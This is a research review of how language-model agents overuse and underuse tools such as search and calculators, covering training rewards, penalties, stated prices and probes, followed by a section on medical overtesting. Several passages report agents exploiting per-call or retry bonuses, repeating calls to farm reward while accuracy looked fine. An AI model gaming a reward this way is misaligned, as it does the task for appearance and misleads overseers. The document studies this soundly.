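| AIME 2024 | 10.42% (1.4) | 40.00% (4.5) | 35.83% (2.3) |
| AIME 2025 | 2.92% (1.5) | 23.33% (8.6) | 24.17% (2.5) |
| Average | 24.68% (1.4) | 51.89% (5.1) | 50.81% (1.7) |

The penalty removed two thirds of the calls, and average accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. On the grade-school problems, it removed nearly all the calls without lowering accuracy. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems that the model attempted eight times each, accuracy fell from 40.00% to 35.83%, or 10 fewer correct answers out of 240. Chance alone could explain a drop of that size, or the model may have needed some of the missing calls. In the 32B model, the penalty reduced calls on all three benchmarks, while accuracy rose slightly on two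 and fell slightly on the third.

The penalized models had more training than the models they are compared with, which could have hidden some loss of accuracy. They also trained with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 16, but this probably matters little, because average calls stayed between 4.7 and 5.1 when Zeng and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem. Zeng and colleagues caution that their results cover only mathematics with a Python tool and may not carry over to search engines or other tools.

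### Searching up to the limit

A similar pattern appears with search. In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2026) trained a 3B model with the Search-R1 method of Jin and colleagues and allowed at most three searches per question. The model averaged 3.00 searches on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and 2.98 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset.

An average of 3.00 means that the model used its full allowance of searches on almost every question. Yet the same base model, trained without any search tool, answered 26.5% of the HotPotQA questions correctly. Models that Gul and colleagues trained with a penalty on searches were nearly as accurate as the unpenalized one and made only about 1.1 searches per question. The researchers capped the number of searches to save computation and memory, so the average doesn't show how many the model would have made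 without a limit.

But free searching didn't always lead to more searches. On Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough, the same method settled at 1.0 search per question. A second search would probably return much the same passages, so it would earn no more reward than answering after the first, and training wouldn't reinforce it. The first search did help on average, and the model made it even for questions it could have answered from memory.

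### Do more calls mean better answers?

Some evidence suggests that calls increase in training because they help. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on a number puzzle raised the average number of calls per rollout from below one to about one, while accuracy improved. Zeng and colleagues' 7B model also made more calls on harder benchmarks, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 nearly quadrupled as its calls increased.

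The penalty results rule out the strongest version of this reply, which is that the trained model needed all its calls. If it had, removing two thirds of them should have lowered accuracy by far more than one point. Most calls were unnecessary by the end of training on the grade-school problems and AIME 2025, though some may have been useful on AIME 2024.

Calls might still have helped the model learn, even if it no longer needed them afterwards. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) suggests that calls can provide a useful learning signal early in training even when the finished model rarely makes them. It studied agents that answer questions about images. With an outcome-only reward, their tool use fell to about 2% of rollouts while accuracy rose to 59.2%. Zeng and colleagues applied their penalty only after a full round of outcome-only training, so their experiment doesn't show what would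 have happened with a penalty from the beginning.

The image agents also show that agents don't always make more tool calls when calls are free. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found the same decline in mathematics. A 1.5B version of Qwen2.5, trained with ReTool, the method that Zeng and colleagues followed, increasingly answered without tools as its training accuracy improved. The outcome-only reward led to too few calls here. A method that assigns credit to individual steps differently kept the model using tools and did better on new problems.

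Training can make tool calls more or less frequent, depending on whether p₁, the success rate with the tool, exceeds p₀, the success rate without it. p₁ depends on how well the model currently uses the tool. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems unaided but only 35% with a tool, because many of its calls contain errors. Training discourages the calls, even though with practice the tool might have raised the model's success rate to 60%. Once calls are rare, the model has little chance to get better at making them. A model that already uses the tool well when reinforcement learning begins starts with p₁ > p₀, so its calls can become more frequent.

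*ToolVision* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens behaviour the model learned from earlier examples, and that outcome-only rewards can suppress exploration of tools. Earlier training can also lead to too many tool calls. *CARE-PO* (2026) cites evidence that models call tools too readily even before they are trained as agents. An outcome-only reward would not correct that tendency where the extra calls don't harm the final answer.

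### Rewards for the call itself

Developers who see tool use decline sometimes reward it directly. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* tests a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that involve a tool call. A correct answer with the tool then earns 1.1 instead of 1, so calling it yields a higher expected reward whenever 1.1p₁ > p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the model's accuracy with and without the tool. A model that is right 90% of the time unaided would earn more by calling the tool even if its accuracy fell to 82%. In the experiment, the bonus substantially increased tool calls both on questions the model could answer without the tool and on those it couldn't.

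*Diversity Over Frequency* found that a similar bonus made tool use nearly universal, but accuracy was only 59.9%, compared with 59.2% under the outcome-only reward. *ToolVision* therefore gives its bonus only for tool calls on questions where the tool helped, which it determines before reinforcement learning by comparing rollouts with and without the tool on each question.

The form of a bonus determines how easily an agent can exploit it. *SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.1 if the agent searched at least once and its answer is at least partly right, so a second search earns no further bonus. Srinivasan rewarded the toy agent with 0.1 for every call to a suitable tool, including repeated ones. After the penalty of 0.01 per step, each repeated call earned a net 0.09. The agent made 8.1 calls per task, using most of its ten available steps. It still answered 98% of tasks correctly, so measuring accuracy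 alone would hardly have revealed the problem.

Some search agents receive a reward for trying again. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists the formula for one of them, ReZero, which gives a reward of 1 for the first retry, γ for the second, γ² for the third and so on, if the output has the right format. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. With γ = 0.9, five retries would add up to about 4.1. The shrinking rewards limit the total, but every retry still increases it.

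A more careful approach pays for what the agent learns from a call. *IG-Search* (2026) measures how much the documents from search step t raise the model's probability of producing the correct answer a*. It defines the information gain as

IG_t = log π(a* | real documents) − (1/N) Σ_j log π(a* | random documents j),

where π is the model's probability and the random documents come from searches for other questions. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 with the real documents and 0.2 with random ones, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. A search that returns nothing relevant should earn about zero.

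This kind of reward can also be negative. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), an agent searching for a magazine retrieved a page about a song with the same name and received a reward of −0.915. The method can also reward a good search when the agent later makes a mistake and gives the wrong answer, whereas an outcome-only reward would count that search as part of the failure.

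But information gain still differs from the value of information. In *IG-Search*, documents that raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.99 earn a small reward, even if the model would have given the same answer without them. Documents that raise it from 0.01 to 0.10 earn 2.3, even if the model still answers wrongly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raise this objection to choosing questions by information gain. The reward also depends on a comparison with random documents. If those distract the model, a search can earn a reward merely for returning something less distracting, even when the model would have answered as well without searching. And because the formula includes no penalty for searching, an agent can collect small gains until it reaches a cap.

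*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) shows that rewarding tool calls without regard to what they return can make answers worse. In one version, the agent was rewarded only for having a suitable goal for each call. Late in training, its score for suitable goals rose while its score for correct answers collapsed. The answer score stayed stable when the reward also depended on the information returned, and adding a term to discourage repeated goals reduced the number of text searches.

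### Announcing a price after training

If training with free information only taught a model that calls are free, stating a price in the prompt would be enough to correct it. The model would compare each call's expected gain with its price and skip calls that weren't worth making. If training instead creates a habit of calling, the model may keep making calls after the incentive to do so is gone.

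*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of such a habit. Its first training stage rewarded a model for using image tools. The second rewarded only correct answers, yet the model kept making about three to five calls per question. A model trained on the same data and prompts without the first stage stayed near one call. However, the second stage did not penalize tool calls, so the habit could reduce the model's reward only by leading to wrong answers.

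Most experiments that state a price have used off-the-shelf models. Wu and colleagues gave open models a budget of $10,000 for 500 questions, varied the price of a web search and told them how many searches remained. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. Gemma3-27B and one version of Qwen3-30B often overspent even when a search cost more than $50, at which point the budget covers fewer than 200 searches. When the prompt left out the number of remaining searches, none of the models controlled its spending.

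Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on questions about obscure facts. The prompt stated how much a search would reduce the reward for a correct answer. With its reasoning mode off, the model searched for 97.7% of the questions and barely responded to the size of this reduction. With reasoning on, it searched for 61.4% but still responded only weakly. Always searching would have earned a slightly lower average reward than never searching (0.213 against 0.226), even though it more than doubled accuracy.

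Instructing an agent to use fewer tools is also an imprecise way to correct overuse. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that such prompts removed calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. For one 4B model, each call avoided on a hard task reduced accuracy 2.5 times as much as one avoided on an easy task.

These results may have an explanation other than a habit from training. Ding and colleagues also gave Qwen3 a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize and checking a box reduces the reward. The model followed the best policy in 94% of cases when the prompt stated each box's chance of holding the prize, but in only 23% when it didn't. The model could evidently weigh the lost reward against the probabilities when it was given them, so its main difficulty with the factual questions may have been judging its own chance of being right.

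An agent can fail to respond to a limit for an even simpler reason, which is that it does not track how much of its budget remains. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a budget of either 30 or 100 tool calls, and the model made about 14 searches in both cases. This standard agent did not track its remaining calls, and agents that tracked them performed better.

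None of these studies tested one model with the same stated prices before and after free-information training, a comparison that would separate the effect of training from the model's other weaknesses. There is better evidence that further training can undo the habit. When Zeng and colleagues introduced their penalty, the 7B model's average number of calls on the AIME problems fell from 6.83 to 2.77. But that penalty was fixed and part of the reward, so the model could learn to make fewer calls without learning to adjust to a stated price.

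## Needless tool calls in today's language models

Most of the models in those training experiments were small and open. Wu and colleagues also tested a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and six open models for needless calls. They took 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations and asked each model what it knew about them. The score was the share of factual claims in the answer that GPT-4o could confirm using web search. Each model answered first without a search tool, then with a compulsory search, then with a free choice. The hindsight column uses the better of the first two answers for each item. The random column shows the expected score if the model searched for the same share of items as it did when free to choose, but the items were picked at random.

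| Model | No search | Always search | Own choice (share searched) | Random choice, same share | Best choice in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 (60%) |
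| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched for about the right number of items (32%, against 39% for the best choice in hindsight) but chose them poorly. Its searches did not raise its average score, and searching for the same number of items at random would have worked as well. GPT-OSS-120B chose items much better than chance but searched for only half as many as the best choice in hindsight. Three of the open models searched nearly every time, while Mistral never searched and scored 0.13 lower than when it was forced to.

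The hindsight score is an upper bound, as Wu and colleagues point out, because no real agent sees both outcomes before it chooses. Luck also raises the score. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, with or without a search. The better of two attempts will be right 75% of the time, even though searching doesn't help. GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary, so some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 must come from this kind of luck. The comparison with random choice doesn't have this bias.

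### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues break the decision to call a tool into three parts. A model needs the tool for item x if its score without the tool, s₀(x), falls below an acceptable level, which was 0.9 for these answers. The utility of the call is the change in score that it brings,

Δ(x) = s₁(x) − s₀(x),

where s₁(x) is the score with the tool. A call is affordable if this gain justifies its price. With a budget of K calls, the best allocation gives them to the K items with the largest positive gains. Utility in this sense is what one call turned out to achieve, whereas the value of information is what the agent could expect from it beforehand.

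Need sets a ceiling on utility, because an answer that already scores 0.95 can gain at most 0.05. But need does not guarantee utility, since the tool may return nothing useful. The results for GPT-OSS-120B show both points. They sort the answers into low, middle and high bands and count how many changed band when the model had to search:

| | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed help (350 items) | 154 | 188 | 8 |
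| Did not need help (150 items) | 0 | 102 | 48 |

Searching improved fewer than half of the answers that needed help and made nearly a third of the others worse. Sorting answers into bands exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because an answer in the top band can only stay there or fall, so any random variation in the second attempt looks like harm.

Searching can make even a strong model less accurate overall. On 314 short factual questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, GPT-5.5 got 65% right without searching and 57% right when it had to search. Choosing in hindsight when to search got 76% right, with searches for 11% of the questions. Forced searching must therefore have corrected about 11% of the answers and spoiled about 19%. When GPT-5.5 could choose, it searched for 49% of the questions and got 66% right. Wu and colleagues limited each response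 to 512 tokens, which they note may understate how much tools help models that can reason for longer.

Models also overused calculators, even though a calculator returns no misleading pages. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of a set of multiplication problems unaided but used the calculator for 66% of them. The calculator was local and free, so the only harm was extra text and delay, and accuracy rose to 100%. For Llama3.2-3B, however, being required to use the calculator on 1,319 word problems with large numbers corrected 10 answers and made 219 correct ones wrong, because the model often failed to use the tool's output properly. When it had the choice, it still called the calculator on 97% of these problems.

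When Wu and colleagues limited the number of searches, the models also used them on the wrong items. A few models sometimes found the single most useful search under the tightest budgets, but their choices matched the ideal ranking much less closely as the budget grew. That ranking is hard to match because it draws on all 500 items, while the models saw them one at a time.

### Searching for answers that do not exist

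Searching can't answer some questions. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some are about something nobody knows yet, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup. Others have a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or leave out an essential detail, such as whether "Georgia" means the country or the US state. A model succeeds on these questions by abstaining, which includes saying it doesn't know, pointing out the problem or asking for clarification.

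Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Every model's accuracy improved by at least ten percentage points, while the drop in abstention was uneven. Correct abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5% in one small model, Hermes3-3B, but by an average of only 2.5 points in the other eight, and it rose slightly in one of those, Kimi-K2. Search therefore did little harm to abstention in most of the models, but even without search they correctly abstained only about half the time.

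Xie and colleagues also varied the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make. The average of its two scores was 57.4% with no searches, 59.9% with a limit of one and 60.9% with a limit of three, and no higher limit did better. Raising the limit from three to 19 nearly doubled the cost per correct response. At the highest limit, the rate of correct abstention was six points lower than with no searches.

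To count the excess directly, the researchers took the responses that six models got right, removed the last searches one by one and made the model answer again. The models had made an average of 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70.5% too many, though it amounts to about one extra search for every four questions. Like Wang and colleagues' standard, this measure relies on hindsight.

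The models may fail to abstain partly because of the text they retrieve. Writers record what people know far more often than what nobody knows, so a search on an unanswerable question tends to return pages that seem to support some answer. The models abstained only 16 to 20% of the time when all the relevant evidence seemed to support an answer, compared with 89 to 99% when all of it suggested that the question had no answer. Only 13 to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that they had no answer. These results don't prove that the documents caused the abstentions, because the most obviously unanswerable questions may also be the ones that writers have described as unanswerable. Xie and colleagues tested the idea by adding ten artificial documents for each question that suggested it had no answer. Correct abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because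 the search system seldom ranked the new documents highly.

Changing the prompt worked better. Telling the models that they could abstain raised correct abstention to 60.2%, and giving examples raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases. A few lines of instruction can thus more than offset the average drop in correct abstention that search causes.

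GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain from an unanswerable question after it had just dealt with several answerable ones, but its abstention rate held steady after a run of unanswerable ones. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy by only half a point and reduced abstention by only 1.2 points, while the cost per correct response almost tripled. Part of that added cost comes from the reasoning itself, so it is not a clean measure of extra searching.

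### Wasted calls in long tasks

Long tasks leave more room for wasted calls than short factual questions do. *CARE-PO* examined 221 runs by two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require several kinds of tool. In 183 of the runs (82.8%), the agent could have dropped a call, or merged it with a neighbouring one, without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. Those 183 runs contained 5.7 removable calls on average. Across all 221 runs, 68.0% of calls were removable, and these figures imply about seven calls per run, of which roughly two were essential.

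The 9B model made a removable call in 85.7% of its runs, and the 27B model did so in 80.2%. From this similarity, *CARE-PO* concludes that the training objective is a more likely cause of needless calls than a lack of skill. That is plausible given how outcome-only rewards affect the number of calls, but the two models come from the same family and share much more than their objective, so the similarity could have other causes.

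The diagnosis distinguishes three kinds of waste:

- Calls that add nothing, such as an aimless search, a second check of a confirmed result or one lookup split into several. These are the most common and the least harmful.
- Repeated calls, which closely match an earlier call in both request and result. Some runs end in a loop of them that continues until the agent reaches its limit, so it never gives an answer.
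- Evidence gaps, in which a useful clue appears and the agent ignores it. The searches that follow add nothing, but the greater loss is that the agent often gets the answer wrong.

Repeated calls and evidence gaps are rarer, but answers are wrong more often when they occur. Counting calls does not distinguish repeated calls from others or detect ignored clues. An agent could therefore make fewer calls and look more efficient while still having its most damaging fault.

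The 68.0% probably overstates overuse, because this diagnosis relies on hindsight too. It also includes calls that could have been merged. Running two searches instead of one wastes a fee and some time, but each may have returned something the agent needed.

### Calls that the models missed

Overuse and underuse often occur in the same model. Wu and colleagues repeated their test of GPT-OSS-120B with a different search engine, Perplexity. Searching would have improved the answers on 173 of the 500 items, but the model searched for only 79 of these, missing more than half. It also searched for 65 items on which searching did not help, so nearly half of its searches brought no improvement.

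Missed calls do not always come from caution about cost. Wu and colleagues also asked models to square numbers of up to 40 digits, with the same free calculator. On 656 of 1,000 problems, Mistral3.1-24B got the answer wrong on its own but would have got it right with the calculator. It failed to use the calculator on 305 of those, and used it on 204 other problems where it made no difference. Its accuracy was 35%, compared with 66% when it had to use the calculator.

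Sometimes a model decides to call a tool but fails to do so, which would look like restraint in an evaluation that counts calls. When *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* asked models to consider whether they needed a tool before acting, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that it would call one but then produced no valid call, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

### Do models call tools when they know less?

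Zeng and colleagues had a model attempt each mathematics problem 1,024 times without tools and used the share of correct attempts as the measure of its knowledge. The problems came from the same grade-school and AIME sets as in the penalty experiment. The model then attempted each problem eight more times with a Python interpreter available.

Zeng and colleagues found no consistent link between the models' knowledge and their tool use. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time unaided. The interpreter helped this model most on problems it solved 20 to 40% of the time unaided, and lowered its accuracy on those it solved more than about 80% of the time. On problems with unaided success below 20%, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call. The researchers suggest that the models mistakenly treated these problems as already solved.

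A weak link does not by itself show that a model is making a mistake. A call's value depends on how much the tool raises the chance of success, so a model has no reason to call a tool on a problem it has no hope of solving with or without it. An ideal agent would make few calls on the easiest and hardest problems and most of its calls on those in between, where the tool changes the result. Qwen3-8B departed from this pattern by making many calls on problems it could nearly always solve. The number of such calls depends heavily on the set-up, however. In another test in the same paper, Qwen3-8B made only 0.56 calls per problem on the grade-school problems that it could usually solve unaided.

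Zeng and colleagues also checked for harm in that other test, which covered 16 models. They called a problem simple if the model solved it in at least four of eight unaided attempts. With the interpreter, the average accuracy of the six commercial and other leading models fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on the rest. Both changes are partly an effect of the sorting, because the same eight attempts were used to sort the problems and to measure unaided accuracy. Problems that a model had solved by luck could count as simple, so a fresh set of attempts would score lower on the simple problems even without tools.

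For example, GPT-5.2's accuracy on simple problems fell by 4.3 points, but it averaged only 0.10 tool calls per problem, so at most a tenth of its attempts included one. To explain the whole drop, the calls would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one in more than four in ten of those attempts. The sorting, or the tool instructions in the prompt, probably explains some of the drop. Neither is likely to explain Llama3.2-3B's fall from 88.6% to 39.4%, which resembles the same model's trouble with the calculator.

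Many models also call tools that are irrelevant to the task. When every available tool was irrelevant, the leading models still called one about 20% of the time and the open models about 38%. Uncertainty about the answer could not justify these calls, because the tools could not have reduced it.

To correct the models' judgement, Zeng and colleagues collected 1,024 attempts at each training problem and paired correct solutions that used the tool little or not at all with ones that used it excessively. They then trained the models on these pairs using direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair. The average number of tool calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to use the interpreter.

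Accuracy mostly rose too. ReTool-32B went from 87.3% to 94.2% on the grade-school problems and also improved on both AIME sets. Qwen3-8B gained 3.5 points on the grade-school problems, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 43.3% to 33.3%. That set has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to three problems and may be chance. The model may also have learned to make fewer calls on easy problems and then done the same on problems where the calls were useful.

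### Reading need from hidden states

Asking a model whether it needs help is an unreliable way to find out. Wu and colleagues worded the question in three ways and got noticeably different answers. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched on items where it had said it needed no help. But a model may contain information about its own limits that its answers don't reflect.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* looked for information about whether a tool is needed in the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. The study uses its own benchmark, When2Tool, which tests whether a model can do a calculation, recall a fact or follow a procedure without help. Easy tasks include small sums and the capital of France. Hard ones include arithmetic with numbers in the trillions and questions about invented events, which the model can't answer without a tool. With no special instructions,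 Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and noted whether the model failed the task without tools. They trained a probe on 900 such examples and tested it on 2,250 new tasks. The probe is a linear classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether the model will need a tool. Across six models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs the tool than to one that does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

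The paper's title describes this as knowledge, but the probe may partly have learned to recognize tasks that look hard. To check this on Qwen3-4B, the researchers trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, then used each probe to decide when the model should call a tool. At about 0.46 calls per task, the model got 84.8% of tasks right with the original probe and 82.2% with the second. The scores are close, which suggests that apparent difficulty explains a good part of the result. On six sets of ordinary factual questions, the probe trained on When2Tool reached only about 0.7 to 0.8 without retraining, so it was still somewhat informative, but much less than on the benchmark.

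The probe can steer the model. If it predicts that no tool is necessary, the system begins the model's response with the sentence "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it begins the response with one that introduces a tool call. Across the six models, this cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. Qwen3-1.7B lost no accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B lost about ten points and Llama-3.3-70B gained five.

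Steering by the probe showed promise on real search tasks, but its advantage over prompting was less clear. On 250 HotPotQA questions, it reduced Qwen3-4B's searches from 802 to 404, while accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. A prompt that made tool use mandatory reduced searches to 367 with no change in accuracy. This odd result suggests that the model tended by default to keep searching after its first search, and that deciding whether to search at all addresses only part of the problem.

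Asking the model whether it can solve a task without tools can recover some of the same information as the probe, if the system reads the probability of a "No" and not just the answer. When the system used this probability to decide whether to call a tool, Qwen3-4B got 87.1% of When2Tool tasks right with about 0.76 calls per task. The probe achieved 90.4%.

Training the model on good decisions worked less well. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples in which it answered directly if it could and called a tool if it could not. Afterward, it still made about one call per task, slightly more than before. The training by Zeng and colleagues may have worked better because it showed the model two solutions to the same problem, one frugal and one wasteful, that differed mainly in the number of calls.

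All these probes predict need, but an agent must also judge utility, meaning whether a search would improve the answer. Wu and colleagues trained small neural networks on hidden states to predict each. Over six open models and three sets of questions, AUROC averaged only 0.68 for need and 0.63 for utility, and need was easier to predict in 13 of the 18 combinations. Need depends only on the model and the question, whereas utility also depends on what the search engine returns and how well the model uses it. Giving the utility predictor a description of the tool did not reliably help.

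Predicted need is often a good enough guide to when a model should search. When Qwen3-30B-IT could search for at most 40% of the 500 names and terms, letting the need predictor choose which ones raised its score from 0.74 to 0.78. But on a set of factual questions from real users, the predictor made GPT-OSS-120B search for 68% of the questions instead of 38%, and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Forcing this model to search had already lowered its score on the same questions from 0.53 to 0.45, so searching did not help with many of the questions it could not answer alone.

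## Overtesting in medicine and attempts to curb it

Doctors, like language models, can order tests at other people's expense. A doctor chooses the blood test or scan, but an insurer pays most of the bill and the patient bears the radiation, the waiting and any consequences of the result. Health economists have studied this arrangement for more than half a century. They have estimated the waste, looked for its causes and tried several remedies on doctors and patients, including putting a price on tests.

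### How much testing is wasted

MedPAC (2026) defines low-value care as services with little or no clinical benefit, or with a risk of harm that outweighs the benefit. MedPAC is the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that covers most older Americans. It applied 31 measures of low-value care to every fee-for-service claim from 2023. The measures flag, for example, scans for ordinary back pain and prostate cancer tests in men of 75 or older. Each measure has a broad version, which catches more low-value care but also flags some appropriate care, and a narrow version, which wrongly flags fewer services but misses more low-value care.

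| | Broad measures | Narrow measures |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value services per 100 patients | 74 | 36 |
| Patients with at least one | 37% | 23% |
| Spending | $5.9 billion | $2.0 billion |

The list includes some treatments, such as spinal injections for back pain. Tests dominate the count, while procedures make up much of the spending.

The two versions differ so much because an insurance claim records what the doctor did but only roughly why. A claim for a back scan may not show that the patient had lost feeling in one leg. *Supply of interventional cardiologists and the provision of lower-value Percutaneous Coronary Interventions*, which uses claims to study operations on narrowed heart arteries, explains that such data lack the detail to judge individual cases but can still be informative about a population.

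Kim and Fendrick (2025), in *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, used strict definitions of 47 low-value services and estimated their cost at $4.4 billion a year for 2018 to 2020. The trade publication BenefitsPRO (2021) puts the cost of low-value care at $76 billion to $101 billion a year, but this range covers the whole United States and isn't limited to a short list of services.

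Claims data are imprecise, but their more important limitation here is that they can reveal overuse but not underuse, because a test that nobody ordered leaves no claim. *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing*, a meta-analysis of 15 years of studies, found average overuse of 20.6% and average underuse of 44.8%, although the underuse figure came from only a fifth as many studies. Overuse is a share of the tests that doctors ordered, and underuse is a share of the occasions on which they should have ordered one, so these figures don't mean that missed tests outnumber unnecessary ones by two to one.

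The same test can be both overused and underused. *Overtesting and undertesting in primary care*, by O'Sullivan, Albasri and colleagues, reviewed studies in which doctors failed to order an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) in 54 to 89% of the cases that called for one. In the studies of overuse, 77 to 92% of echocardiograms were inappropriate.

### Why doctors order too many tests

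Patients have little reason to question a test that might help, because insurance pays most of the bill. Of the $4.4 billion that Kim and Fendrick counted, patients paid about $800 million, or 18%, and many older Americans have supplementary insurance that covers part of their share.

Fee-for-service payment gives providers a financial reason to do more tests. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, studied a change in Medicare's regional pricing that raised fees in some areas and lowered them in others for reasons unrelated to patients' needs. A 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care, and non-radiologists performed more MRI scans.

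But overtesting also occurs where doctors earn nothing from it. The US Veterans Health Administration pays its doctors salaries, yet *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery* found that almost half of 69,070 cataract operations there followed at least one low-value test.

The effect of fear of lawsuits is harder to isolate, because doctors who cite it may have other reasons too. The fear has a basis, since according to *Laboratory Demand Management Strategies*, reviews of closed malpractice claims found that failure to order the right test contributed to 55% of missed or delayed diagnoses in outpatient care and 58% in emergency departments. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) estimated the effect using US military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue over negligent care but their families could. Immunity from lawsuits reduced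 spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This effect is too small to account for most of the waste. Like malpractice law, an outcome-only reward penalizes a missed finding and ignores an unnecessary test.

Habit and convenience account for some of the rest. In Nautilus' *Why Doctors Test Too Much* (2025), a doctor describes women who arrive at a hospital to give birth and are automatically tested for COVID-19, even without symptoms, because a box on the electronic order form stayed ticked after the policy changed. The essay also describes emergency rooms that draw blood before patients see a doctor, to speed up the visit. From the 1960s onward, hospitals adopted batteries of tests before surgery, on the assumption that early and frequent testing would catch disease before it caused symptoms.

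### What follows a test

A slightly abnormal test result can lead to a second test, a visit to a specialist and sometimes a treatment. Researchers call this sequence a care cascade, and it can cost much more than the original test.

Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, measured cascades of follow-up care after electrocardiograms (ECGs) done before cataract surgery. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity. Cataract surgery is so safe that routine tests beforehand don't improve its results, but up to 43% of ECGs in healthy surgical patients look abnormal in some way. The researchers followed 110,183 Medicare patients without known heart disease who had the surgery, 12,408 of them after an ECG. They counted heart tests, treatments, cardiology visits, hospital stays and new diagnoses over the next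 90 days, then subtracted the rate among patients who had no heart test before surgery.

The ECG group had 5 to 11 additional events per 100 patients. Most were further tests, and only 0.33 per 100 patients were treatments. The extra care cost up to $565 per patient, compared with just over $50 for the ECG itself. Nationally, the extra care came to about $35 million a year, on top of $3.3 million for the ECGs.

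The ECG may not have caused all of this gap. Patients who had one were slightly older and sicker and lived in areas with more cardiologists, and the study could adjust only for differences that appear in claims. Total Medicare spending was $1,707 higher per patient in the ECG group, three times the amount tied to cascades, which suggests that these patients received more care of every kind. But even if the ECG caused only a fifth of the $565, the follow-up would have cost twice as much as the test.

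Such tests are also common outside surgery. In *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (2020), the same group found that 19% of Medicare patients received a routine ECG, urine test or thyroid test at their annual wellness visit. Cancer screening can set off longer cascades. Kim and Fendrick cite an earlier finding that every dollar spent on low-value prostate cancer tests led to another $6 of related care.

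A cascade can do harm even when the first result is correct, because the test may have found a real disease that would never have troubled the patient. This is called overdiagnosis, and the best-known case is in South Korea. The country began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. The programme did not include thyroid cancer, but cheap ultrasound scans of the neck became widespread. According to *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*, the rate of new thyroid cancers rose tenfold, from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012. The additional tumours were mostly small. *A qualitative study of women's views on overdiagnosis and screening* reports that tumours under a centimetre made up 6% of those found in 1962 and 43% in 2009.

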